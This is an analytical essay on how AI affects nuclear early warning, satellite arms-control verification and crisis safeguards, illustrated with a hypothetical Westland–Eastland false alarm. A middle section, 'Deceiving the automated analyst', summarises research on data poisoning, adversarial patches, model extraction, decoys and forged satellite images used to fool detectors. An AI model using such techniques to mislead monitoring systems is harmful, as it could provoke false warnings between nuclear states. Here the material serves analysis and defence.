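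Fusion can cancel out random errors, but it can also hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose a satellite reading is 10,000 times more likely during an attack than otherwise, while a radar that would detect half of all real attacks detects nothing. A program that multiplies the two likelihood ratios gets 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000, and may report an attack with high confidence. Under the American rule, the launch would not be well established, because only one kind of sensor had reported it. An officer who receives only the combined result would not know that the radar had detected nothing.

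Richter and Tom found other signs that China values speed over caution. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. A research director in China's missile force later received official praise for removing security measures that slowed command. But a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have a system for it.

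Their conclusion about the two-sensor rule is plausible but tentative, as they acknowledge. Engineers tend to propose technical fixes, and a government might not let them publish its nuclear launch rules. There is stronger evidence that some Chinese experts expect AI to distinguish real warnings from false ones without slowing the response. If those experts are too optimistic, a false launch warning would be most dangerous just after an American alert, when Chinese officers would already be expecting an attack.

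### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought each other in May 2025. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* uses the hours after Indian strikes on 10 May to illustrate how AI can spread disinformation, which it lists as one of three ways AI could start an unintended war. Fabricated material can mislead officials as well as the public, but this is a separate problem from a detector misidentifying a launcher.

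India has software that could contribute to military intelligence. Saalman's SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), lists AI for imagery and reconnaissance on India's Rafale fighters and for evaluating patterns of threat. Neither India's possession of these tools nor the disinformation shows that the tools influenced a decision in May 2025. To establish whether machine learning affected either side's nuclear assessments, historians would need to know what information the software produced about the other side's launchers and storage sites, how analysts interpreted it, and whether leaders read their conclusions.

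The two countries have forces that could set off the loop. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) includes commercial satellite images of mobile launchers in Pakistan sharp enough to distinguish types by size and number of axles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought in 2020 that Pakistan had been slow to recognise that dispersing all its missiles could escalate a confrontation to nuclear war.

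### When watching calms a crisis

Monitoring can also stop a crisis from growing, most simply by showing that nothing has happened. A day with no launchers detected on the roads is evidence against an attack, but its strength depends on how often the detector misses them. With the Westland figures, if the detector catches 95 per cent of departures, a report of no movement cuts the odds of an attack to about a sixth of their earlier value. If it catches only 30 per cent, because cloud or woodland hides the launchers, the same report cuts them to three quarters. An agency that wants to reassure its leaders therefore needs to know its false-negative rate, while the danger of a mistaken alert depends more on false positives.

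Radar can sometimes provide this reassurance at night or through cloud. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes a form of radar change detection that compares images taken from the same orbital path. It can reveal that heavy vehicles have disturbed a road, even when an ordinary photograph shows no difference. In the Westland case, undisturbed ground between the garages and the gates would have suggested that the launchers had never left.

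Monitoring can also expose a bluff. It gave American and British officials more than the wording by which to judge Putin's nuclear announcement of February 2022. But if governments learn that nobody believes an announcement unless weapons move, they may start moving launchers to be believed. Morić and Korda count visible signals of this kind as an advantage of satellite monitoring, because they convey more than a speech does. The Foreign Policy Research Institute worries that leaders under pressure would misread them. The use of real weapons makes these signals both more credible and more dangerous.

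Horowitz argues that AI could give leaders more time. Recognizing a missile launch faster would leave more minutes to check it, and more time encourages more deliberate thinking. He also argues that armed forces have good reasons to avoid unreliable software, since they want their systems to work and want to keep control of their weapons. The benefit depends on how a government uses the minutes it saves. It could give them to the president, or it could shorten the whole procedure, as the two researchers in Beijing expect the United States to do. An adversary would find it hard to tell which option the government had chosen.

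Not all Chinese experts fear AI surveillance. According to Saalman, a 2018 report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argued that better reconnaissance could give decision-makers more credible information when countries do not trust each other. It also suggested stronger silos as one answer to the threat from AI. In 2026 Sun Chenghao, of the same centre, told the Times that the risks of AI are a serious concern in Beijing. These views are compatible, because a country can benefit from knowing more about its adversary while fearing what the adversary knows about it.

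Accurate images can settle a factual question without resolving the argument about intentions. In 2021, Korda and other researchers found China's new silo fields in commercial images within about a month, partly by looking for the inflatable domes that covered the construction sites. US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the finding. Nobody now seriously disputes that the silos exist, but Zhang and his opponents in Washington still disagree about why China built them.

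### Satellite inspections after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged data, notified each other of changes and allowed inspectors to visit bases. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Three months before it expired, Morić, of Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a way to keep its limits without the on-site inspections that Russia opposed.

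Their idea is for each country to help the other's satellites see its weapons, an approach they call "cooperative technical means". Both countries would reaffirm the old limits, resume exchanging data and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would then carry out remote inspections:

- For silos and submarines, the inspecting country would choose which ones to check and when. The other would open the silo doors, or the missile hatches of a submarine in port, as a satellite passed overhead.
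- Mobile launchers at their bases would carry a code or a simple marking and stand in the open for satellites to count. Crews could cover or remove the simple markings before leaving on patrol.
- For bombers, software would find, classify and count the aircraft in radar images. When the sky cleared, sharper cameras would read codes painted on them.
- To allow a count of warheads, crews would take the cover off a missile's front section and expose the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

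The proposal has a precedent in SALT II, a 1979 arms control agreement. The United States never ratified it, but both superpowers observed it until 1986 and checked each other mainly by satellite and other intelligence. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended New START, the State Department judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. This suggests that satellites and other intelligence can detect a major violation without inspectors. But the Americans were still drawing on years of earlier inspections, and that knowledge will become less useful as Russia's forces change.

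What satellites can monitor depends partly on their image resolution and how often they pass overhead. Morić and Korda say it is uncertain whether commercial satellites, with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, can show if an open silo contains a missile. They think the resolution of American spy satellites, which is 10 centimetres or better, would probably be enough in good conditions. Loading one large Russian missile took about 12 hours, according to an estimate from 2000, so satellites would have to return more often than that to be sure of seeing the loading.

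Other gaps would remain even with perfect images. Satellite images cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so counting re-entry vehicles gives only the maximum number of warheads. They also cannot confirm how many mobile launchers a country has if some stay hidden. On-site inspectors had trouble with this too, because New START gave a country an hour to lock down a base after the other side announced an inspection, and Russia often used the hour to drive launchers out. Morić and Korda acknowledge that their system would initially be less likely than on-site inspections to detect cheating. They argue that large-scale cheating would still be hard to hide, because a country would have to conceal it during many satellite passes over several years.

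That long timescale makes software errors less dangerous in verification than in warning, where officials may have to decide overnight whether to put crews on alert. If an algorithm counts two bombers too many during verification, officials can ask for an explanation and look again the following week. Morić and Korda want a joint commission for such questions.

The agreement would still help warning analysts, because regular counts would give them a reliable baseline for each base. The marked launchers would also give developers many correctly labelled images of real nuclear launchers, which they badly lack. But a detector trained on those images could help an attacker find the same launchers on patrol, so a government that already feared for its missiles might refuse to take part. According to Noude, the Times review found that concern about American AI could make China less willing to limit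 its arsenal. Under the proposal, analysts also might still not know why launchers had dispersed. Even New START did not require Russia to give notice of operational dispersals, so a new agreement would need to add this requirement to prevent false alarms in a crisis.

### When each side is right

Whether monitoring reassures or alarms depends first on whether the country being watched could still retaliate after an attack. Hersman and colleagues argue that openness is stabilising between great powers that are both confident they could. When one side is much weaker, more knowledge of where its weapons are can give both sides a reason to strike first. Satellites over Russian bases are therefore more likely to reassure than drones over North Korea. China is somewhere in between. In 2019 it had good reason to worry, because most of its force could not reach the continental United States. A force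 of 1,000 warheads should give it less reason, if its leaders believe that enough of them would survive.

The kind of monitoring matters too. Occasional images from satellites on predictable orbits can show that launchers are at their bases without tracking them once they leave. Continuous tracking is more threatening because a disarming attack needs it. Secrecy adds to the problem, since a government that discovers a hidden sensor during a crisis has to guess its purpose. The optimists' case is therefore strongest for monitoring that both sides have agreed to, and the pessimists' case is strongest for covert surveillance of a small force.

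Error rates limit even monitoring that both sides have agreed to, because a detector sensitive enough to be reassuring will also raise more false alerts. An agency can ease this tradeoff by checking each alert with a second kind of sensor, if its leaders are willing to wait for the result.

Leaders can also break the loop by explaining what they are doing. Morić and Korda note that governments can share commercial images without revealing what their own spy satellites can do. At 11:30, Westland could send Eastland the photograph of the pipes, admit the mistake and say that it was cancelling the alert. Eastland could then use its own satellites to confirm that crews were unloading the bombers.

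## Deceiving the automated analyst

The pipe lorries in the Westland case looked like missile launchers by accident, but a government, or anyone who wanted two governments to fight, could cause the same mistake on purpose. Armies used dummy tanks and camouflage long before machine learning, and both can fool software as well as people. Software also makes mistakes that no person would make, which gives a deceiver more ways to fool it.

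*The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), by Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, divides attacks on automated satellite analysis into four categories.

- Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from.
- Model evasion changes what a finished model receives, so that it misses or mislabels an object.
- Data inference recovers information about the training data.
- Model extraction builds a copy of a model by sending it many inputs and recording its answers.

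Attackers can use inference and extraction to find out what a detector has learned, which makes evasion easier, but these attacks don't themselves create a false report. Ordinary decoys and forged images fit the list less well because they can fool people too. An inflatable launcher is a real object that a camera records correctly, whereas a forged image shows something no camera recorded.

### Patterns that fool a detector

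Researchers have studied evasion mostly with adversarial patches, printed patterns that lower a detector's score for the object they cover or surround. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested patches on three cars filmed from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone 60 metres up. They put some patches on car roofs and others on the ground around the cars. The ground patches worked better in simulations of the street scene, but the roof patches generally worked better in outdoor tests.

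The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a similar test with a Jeep. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) reports that digitally added patterns cut detections to almost nothing. Printed patterns stopped working once the drone rose above about 30 metres, because the drone's camera could no longer pick them out.

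| Test | Digital result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns on or around cars (Du and colleagues) | Detector's score for the car fell by 71–88% | Score fell by 25–80% |
| Patterns on a Jeep (Zhang and colleagues) | Detections fell almost to zero | Little effect above about 30 metres |
| Reflective objects on vehicles in radar images (Zhang and colleagues) | Average precision fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after retraining | Not tested |

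Du's patterns worked at 40 to 60 metres, so 30 metres is not a general limit. Success depends on how many pixels the pattern fills, and from orbit it fills very few. In half-metre imagery, Du's roof pattern would cover about two pixels by two. Even a pattern over the whole DF-31 launcher that Li measured would have only about 180 pixels, compared with 32,000 in the digital version of Du's roof pattern. At a resolution of 10 centimetres, the launcher would fill about 4,500 pixels. Sharper satellite images are therefore more vulnerable to this trick, though they would also show the pattern more clearly to a human analyst.

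The digital results may also exaggerate how much a pattern's design matters. Woo and Lee (2026) report in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* that a roof pattern cut a detector's average precision from 56 to 6 per cent. They attribute the drop mainly to the design, but a random pattern in the same place cut precision to 20 per cent, about 70 per cent of the same drop. A tarpaulin might do nearly as well. This supports RAND's broader conclusion that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective than attacking the AI.

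Du's team and RAND, in its Jeep test, both assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by attacking a small program that sorted everyday photographs with 73 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about the program, and to 18 per cent when the attacker had neither its design nor its training data. So keeping a model secret may protect it less than its owners hope, at least against someone who can edit the pixels directly. It is much harder to fool a model by painting a truck and waiting for a satellite to photograph it.

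### Corrupted training data

There is less public evidence on poisoning, and most published tests on satellite images are digital. William & Mary's geoLab says in its *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)* that relatively little is known about how susceptible satellite-image models are. Poisoning might not require many corrupted examples, since Pritt noticeably improved an excavator detector by adding only 83 pictures of graders. Launcher detectors have few genuine examples to outweigh bad ones.

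The attacker would still need a way into the training data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that someone who already has access to a system will often find an ordinary cyberattack on its AI more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers. An agency that guards its satellite images closely could be vulnerable through a contractor that labels them.

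An adversary can also manipulate the data without breaking into any system, by changing its own behaviour. If crews drive their launchers out every week for two years, software that learns the base's pattern of life will come to treat these trips as normal. The method is slow and uses a lot of fuel. It would also mislead human analysts in the same way.

### Forged satellite images

In his 2023 talk *Deepfake Geospatial Information*, Alex Glaser of Princeton University could point to few known cases of malicious AI-altered satellite images. Such images have since become easy to make. During the war with Iran, people widely shared an AI-generated picture that seemed to show aircraft shapes painted on the ground as decoys, according to Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026). In July 2026 Google added an AI image editor to Google Earth, then withdrew it within a day after users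 produced plausible scenes of attacks and disasters, according to Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* (2026).

Geoawesome argues that the most dangerous forgery may be a mostly genuine image with one small change, such as an added vehicle near a border. Software that only assesses the image as a whole would not show an analyst which part might be fake.

The best recent test of forgery detectors comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, assembled 18,410 real, synthetic and edited images and trained five detectors to recognise fully synthetic ones. The best two detectors were right 99 per cent of the time when the test images came from familiar sources and image generators. When both the sources and the generators were new, the five detectors scored between 69 and 82 per cent.

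Many of those errors were genuine images that the software classified as fake. One detector rejected 46 per cent of real images from unfamiliar sources. The most accurate of the five wrongly rejected 7 per cent of real images and caught 72 per cent of the fakes. If one image in 1,000 were forged, about 99 per cent of the images that detector flagged would be genuine. A detector could flag images from a newly launched satellite only because it had never been trained on images from that camera.

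Finding the altered part of an image is also difficult. When Arndt's team tested a program on this task, a version trained on an older collection of images had an F1 score of 0.95 on that collection but 0.27 on the new one. Training on the new images raised the score on the new collection to 0.80.

These results cast doubt on high scores from older test collections. *Deepfake Geography* (2025), for example, used about 134,000 images from two earlier collections. Detectors that Arndt and colleagues trained on either of those collections scored between 45 and 77 per cent on the new images, where guessing would give 50. In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (2026), Zaveri and Maiya compared 20 models, which had the most trouble telling authentic images from ones with subtle pixel changes. Zaveri and Maiya also warn that a strong test score does not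 guarantee reliable screening in practice.

To plant a forged image among those from a government's own spy satellites, an outsider would have to break into the links that carry them. It is easier to plant one in public sources, or among commercial images that pass through several companies before an analyst opens them.

### Three reasons to deceive

A government that wants to hide real forces has the easiest task. It owns the launchers, chooses when they move and can hide them in garages, under nets or in woodland without knowing anything about the other side's software. Hiding launchers so that they survive an attack can make a crisis safer, since their owner has less reason to fire early. But it can be dangerous if analysts discover the hidden launchers during a crisis, because a country preparing to strike would hide them too.

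A country could also plausibly fake forces it doesn't have. It controls the ground where it places the decoys, and a decoy good enough to fool a person will probably fool a detector too. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and 80 convincing decoys. An attacker able to destroy 50 of the 100 vehicles would on average leave 10 real launchers, so the decoys help deter a disarming attack. But if the country sends out all 100 during a crisis, its adversary's software may report a dispersal five times larger than the real one, producing a false strategic warning.

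Decoys could also overload analysts with false reports. He suggests that specially designed patterns could theoretically do the same, especially against systems that track moving objects. Zhang and colleagues describe how false positives could take up so much staff time that an agency had to ignore its AI system. But their reassuring conclusions about patterns apply only to hiding objects, because they left decoys for later research.

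A third party that wants to set two nuclear-armed states against each other has a much harder job. It would need to know what each side watches and when a false report would prompt a quick decision. It would also have to get the report into one side's intelligence without controlling the missile base, the crews' radio traffic or the next satellite pass. Placing fake launchers outside another country's garrison is close to impossible. Forging a document or image would be easier, and hacking a company that supplies imagery might be too.

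There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has done this to two nuclear-armed states. But the false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 led the US military to prepare an interception, though nobody had meant to deceive it. A third party's forgery would need to go undetected for only a few hours. Even a forgery that was found quickly might do damage, because Westland officials who discovered an intruder in their imagery system would probably suspect Eastland first.

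### Why several sources help, and when they don't

The usual reply is that a deceiver has to fool more than one kind of sensor. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed pattern does not alter a radar image or an intercepted radio message. A decoy launcher would also need the guards, command vehicle and radio traffic that normally accompany a real one. An analyst who has watched a base for years might notice that the supposed launchers had crossed a bridge too weak to carry real ones.

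Comparing sources works well against crude forgeries. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that someone had hidden on Yandex Maps by pasting squares of trees over it. The squares repeated, and images from other providers showed the buildings underneath.

If a false report has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has a 0.8 per cent chance of passing all three. If the three checks rely on one shared model, that chance could be close to 20 per cent. Different sensors can also fail together without sharing a model. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three sensor systems, which were cameras, radar and laser, failed to identify her. The car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in under six seconds, and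 each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements.

Repeated observation helps less in a short crisis. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a pattern that worked 99 per cent of the time would fail once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for software to follow the vehicle. A satellite system that took four pictures a day would take an average of 25 days to make one correct detection, and would have a 21 per cent chance of making any in a six-day crisis. Both satellite figures assume that each picture is an independent test, but a pattern that works on a parked launcher in the morning will probably still work in the afternoon.

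People are a good defence against tricks that fool only software, but an analyst has to open the image to reject a strange pattern. An article in IEEE Spectrum recommends keeping people involved as a defence against such tricks, but notes that surveillance systems may collect too much data for them to play a substantial part.

### Dismissing a true warning

Officials who know that deception is possible can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026), Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot argue that generative AI lets every side in a war cast lasting doubt on documented events. A warning of attack is easier to doubt than a documented event, because it concerns something that has not happened yet.

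In the Westland example, suspicion alone could change a decision. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a report of launchers leaving all three bases was just enough to reach Westland's alert threshold of about 1 per cent. If officials believe that on any day without an attack there is also a 20 per cent chance that someone will fake such a report, the ratio falls to 3.3 and the chance of an attack falls to 0.3 per cent. They would then leave the alert level alone, even if the report were true and nobody had ever faked one.

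Some scepticism is clearly right, since without it every decoy would work. But nobody has a sound basis for the 20 per cent, so officials can choose a figure that suits what they already believe. Those who expect peace can call an unwelcome image a forgery, and forgery detectors that reject genuine pictures would give them technical grounds for doing so. In 1984, American analysts explained away signs that Soviet leaders were afraid, even without forged images to give them a reason for doubt.

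A country planning a real attack could first plant a forgery that it wanted the other side to find. After exposing a fake report of launchers, officials would probably demand more proof before believing a real one a few days later.

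## Safeguards and what existing commitments cover

Leaders need checks that stop false machine findings without discarding true warnings. In the Westland case, each of the seven steps up to the minister's order was a chance to stop the mistake. The safeguards differ mainly in when a government must spend time and effort on them. Testing takes work long before a crisis, while confirming a finding with another sensor can take hours during one.

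### Testing, and reporting the results

Realistic testing catches a detector that scores well on its test images but would produce mostly false reports in use. If one test image in five shows a launcher, the test is a poor guide to how often the detector will mistake lorries for launchers on ordinary roads. Testers also need many images without launchers, with the right terrain, season and viewing angle. If a detector makes no false reports on n such images, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 images. Analysts would need just over 60 eight-hour shifts, at a minute per image, to confirm that none of them contains a launcher.

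The detection rate is harder to establish. To show with the same confidence that a detector finds at least 95 per cent of launchers, testers would need it to find 59 out of 59. The tests would have to be independent, so 59 pictures of one launcher in one clearing would not be enough. Few agencies are likely to have that many pictures of different launchers under trees or nets. They would also have to repeat the tests after retraining the model.

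None of this delays a warning, because the work happens before a crisis. The NGA accredits models, but it does not appear to have published whether it tests them at the base rates found in real searches.

Test results help only if they reach the reader, so each finding could state how many false alerts to expect. For the 40 garrisons described earlier, a report might read: "Software flagged three garrisons today. It flags three or more by mistake about three days a year." The figure would need a warning that snow or a software update can trigger many false alerts at once. Westland had no error rate for its radar's unusual viewing angle, and stating this in the report would have given its minister a reason to ask for another image.

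The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He warned that using AI to combine many sources may create "false confidence" in the information behind nuclear decisions. Including error rates would reduce that confidence, possibly too far. A leader who reads that 95 per cent of such reports are wrong may ignore one that is right. Each intelligence report should therefore also state how much its finding changes the odds of an attack. The NGA's labels for machine-made products do not appear to include either figure.

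### Why two kinds of sensor work for launches

The American rule of dual phenomenology requires infrared satellites and ground radars to agree on a launch, which catches errors that affect only one kind of instrument. For example, sunlight reflected off clouds can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a missile's radar echo.

Suppose two kinds of sensor each gave ten false launch reports a year, and each report lasted ten minutes. Acting on every report would mean 20 false alarms a year. If the errors were unrelated, false reports from the two kinds of sensor would overlap about once in 260 years.

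Errors in different warning sources can have a common cause. In 1979, test software put a simulated attack on NORAD's displays, and a second display fed by the same computer would have shown the same missiles. To catch such an error, officers have to compare what the sensors themselves detected. If one machine-learning model processed both the infrared and the radar data, a fault in the model could make both results wrong in the same way.

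Agahi describes two ways AI could help check a launch warning. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest faulty equipment. Both might remove false alarms. But comparing signatures only re-examines the infrared data, so it cannot replace radar.

Waiting for radar takes minutes, because the missile must first climb above the radar's horizon. Commanders can still receive an unconfirmed report in the meantime, and intelligence agencies would need to allow the same. Suppose one sensor detects 90 per cent of launcher departures and another detects 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, both sensors will detect the same departure only 63 per cent of the time. An agency that reported only confirmed departures would miss more than a third of them. It could instead report every detection but advise leaders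 to wait for confirmation before raising the alert.

For a missile base, confirmation would have to come from a physically different sensor, and the result should not pass through the model that made the first finding. Westland's 11:30 photograph meets this standard if a person examines it without the software's labels. The ally's report does not, because it came from the same detector and the same image.

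### Why they don't settle intent

The launch rule works because a missile launch produces both heat and a radar echo. Sensors cannot detect an intention to attack in this way. A second sensor can confirm that launchers have left their bases, but this does not establish that an attack is planned, because crews also move launchers for exercises or out of fear.

The Westland figures, which start from a 1 in 1,000 probability of attack, show how little further sensors can add.

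| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports launchers outside all three bases | 6 | 0.6% |
| A different kind of sensor confirms that they are launchers | 10 | 1.0% |
| Two more kinds of sensor also confirm it | 10 | 1.0% |
| Confirmed launchers, plus a separate sign with a ratio of 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

The second sensor rules out misread lorries, which raises the ratio from 6 to 10. Further sensors add nothing, because the remaining uncertainty is about why the launchers moved. The separate sign in the last row helps only if, when launchers are already out, it is ten times as likely before an attack as otherwise. An intercepted order might qualify, but a ban on leave would not if every exercise includes one.

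Evidence like this is scarce and may arrive days before or after the satellite image. Analysts can also interpret it to fit their fears, as Westland's did when they treated radio silence as a sign of attack. This would be harder to do if they wrote down in advance what would count as evidence that an attack is not coming. No government appears to have published a two-source rule for strategic warning.

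### Reviewing the machine's part

Independent review is meant to catch mistakes people add to a machine finding, such as agreeing with a wrong label or counting one image twice. The quickest form of review is to remove the machine finding from the assessment and see whether the recommendation changes. Doing this for Westland would have lowered the estimated probability of attack back to 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the alert threshold. The minister would have learned within minutes that the whole case depended on one radar image.

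A fuller review would give the unlabelled image to an analyst who had not read the draft. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists. Analysts who record their judgement before seeing the software's finding cannot be influenced by it. This takes more time and requires a second qualified analyst on duty every night. An agency could limit the extra work by using this review only when the machine finding would change the recommendation.

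Agahi gives an example of the danger of acting on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence. On 28 February 2026, during the US–Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials in nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI-assisted tools they use in nuclear operations, and it calls for independent audits. An audit could show that analysts routinely skip a check, but it would come too late to correct a current assessment. No nuclear-armed state appears to have announced such audits for its warning intelligence.

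### Limiting what an alert does

If these checks fail, the damage depends on which steps the alert involves. A government can call extra staff to command posts, move aircraft to other airfields, load bombs or prepare missile crews to fire. It can cancel any of these orders, but the adversary may already have seen the preparations.

In the feedback model, an alert of 10 bombers grew to about 28 when each side responded with 80% of what it saw. If Westland had loaded only two bombers in view and hidden its other measures, the alert would have levelled off between five and six bombers. A small enough signal might have drawn no response.

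However, less visible alert steps are not always safer. In October 1973, American missile crews laid their launch keys on the console. Soviet satellites could not detect this, although they might have detected bombers being prepared on Guam. The keys brought the missiles slightly closer to launch, which would have mattered if a false launch warning had followed. Moving unarmed aircraft to other airfields is easier to detect, but it protects the aircraft without shortening the time needed to use a nuclear weapon.

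Secrecy can also fail. The KGB's list of warning signs included calling staff back from holiday, and an adversary that discovers hidden preparations may find them more alarming than announced ones. Leaders sometimes want the adversary to notice their preparations, as Kissinger and his colleagues did in 1973.

If a needless alert had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, the earlier threshold rule would require a 5.7 per cent probability of attack before an alert. If quieter steps removed that risk, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent, so leaders would take them more often and on weaker evidence. That is reasonable only if the steps are in fact low-risk.

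The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to go further and abandon plans for prompt retaliation. That would make a mistaken alert less dangerous because forces would be less ready to respond to a false launch warning. But leaders would have to trust that enough of their weapons would survive an attack, which is hardest for countries with small forces. American commanders can limit an alert to one command or region, but no government appears to have published a rule requiring reversible steps first.

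### Asking the other side first

At 07:15, Westland could have telephoned Eastland and asked about the eleven vehicles. A call could catch a wrong guess about why something moved, which no sensor can do. A simple denial would be almost useless, because a country preparing an attack would deny it too. An explanation that Westland could check would be more useful. For example, Eastland might name the heating contractor and pull the tarpaulin off a lorry as a satellite passed overhead.

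Suppose an innocent country could provide such proof 80 per cent of the time, while an attacker could fake it 5 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent probability of attack would fall to about 0.06 per cent if the proof arrived and rise to about 4.6 per cent if it did not. A call can therefore make a crisis worse, especially if the other side's duty officer has no authority to answer. The call also reveals what Westland's satellites can see and gives a real attacker a chance to stall.

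The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The military line would probably matter more in a mistaken warning. A government deciding whether to raise the alert would not yet know that its software had misread an image, so it would have no AI incident to report. At 11:30, Westland could have used the AI channel to explain its mistake.

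Experts who helped prepare for these talks worried instead that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The other government might then have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The experts' proposals include a red line around nuclear systems, human control over serious cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. No nuclear-armed state appears to have publicly promised to contact an adversary before raising its alert level.

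### What governments have promised

Official commitments on AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern the decision to use the weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording does not cover alert levels or the intelligence used to set them. Westland's government would have complied with it, since a person gave every order and nobody decided to use a nuclear weapon. China has since used less specific language. According to Saalman, a 2025 Chinese white paper on arms control went back to human control over "relevant weapon systems", a phrase that would not normally include software that analyses satellite images.

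American law is similarly narrow. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The statement covers the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. Those protections would not have stopped the Westland minister's order, because it was genuine.

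The United States went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising that people would take part in every step critical to "informing and executing" a decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom have used similar language. "Informing" could include intelligence, but the promise may not cover an assessment behind an alert order, because an alert is not yet a decision to use a weapon. The promise also requires only that a person be involved, so Westland's tired analyst, who looked at a labelled image and agreed with the label, would have satisfied it. Saalman notes that the Trump administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether the American promise still applies.

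The preamble to the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) mentions hallucinations, automation bias and misleading outputs, all of which could affect intelligence. But the resolution calls for human control and oversight only of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". SIPRI counts some early threat detection systems among these, so the resolution probably covers missile-warning software. It probably doesn't cover a general imagery tool such as NGA Maven, which serves many military users. This leaves out much of the AI that armed forces are now adopting. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

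The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour, but calls the resolution a useful platform for further talks. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. This one asked nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control, and put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

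The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a chance to agree on something similar at their review conference in May 2026, but negotiators removed the language on AI in nuclear command and control from the draft. InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed it in earlier versions. The conference then ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a dispute over Iran's compliance with the treaty. The conference works by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Even an agreed text would not have applied to India, Israel or Pakistan, which never joined the treaty.

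### Talks in the autumn of 2026

Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that in September the two governments scheduled the next exchange for November. The White House said the new channel was for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The published announcements did not define "incident".

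After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Unlike the 2024 statement, this agreement is not limited to nuclear weapons. A fuller quotation in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) adds that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". An order to load nuclear bombers might count as a major action, but people already give such orders. The agreement would matter for warning only if "involved" meant that someone had to check the evidence. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

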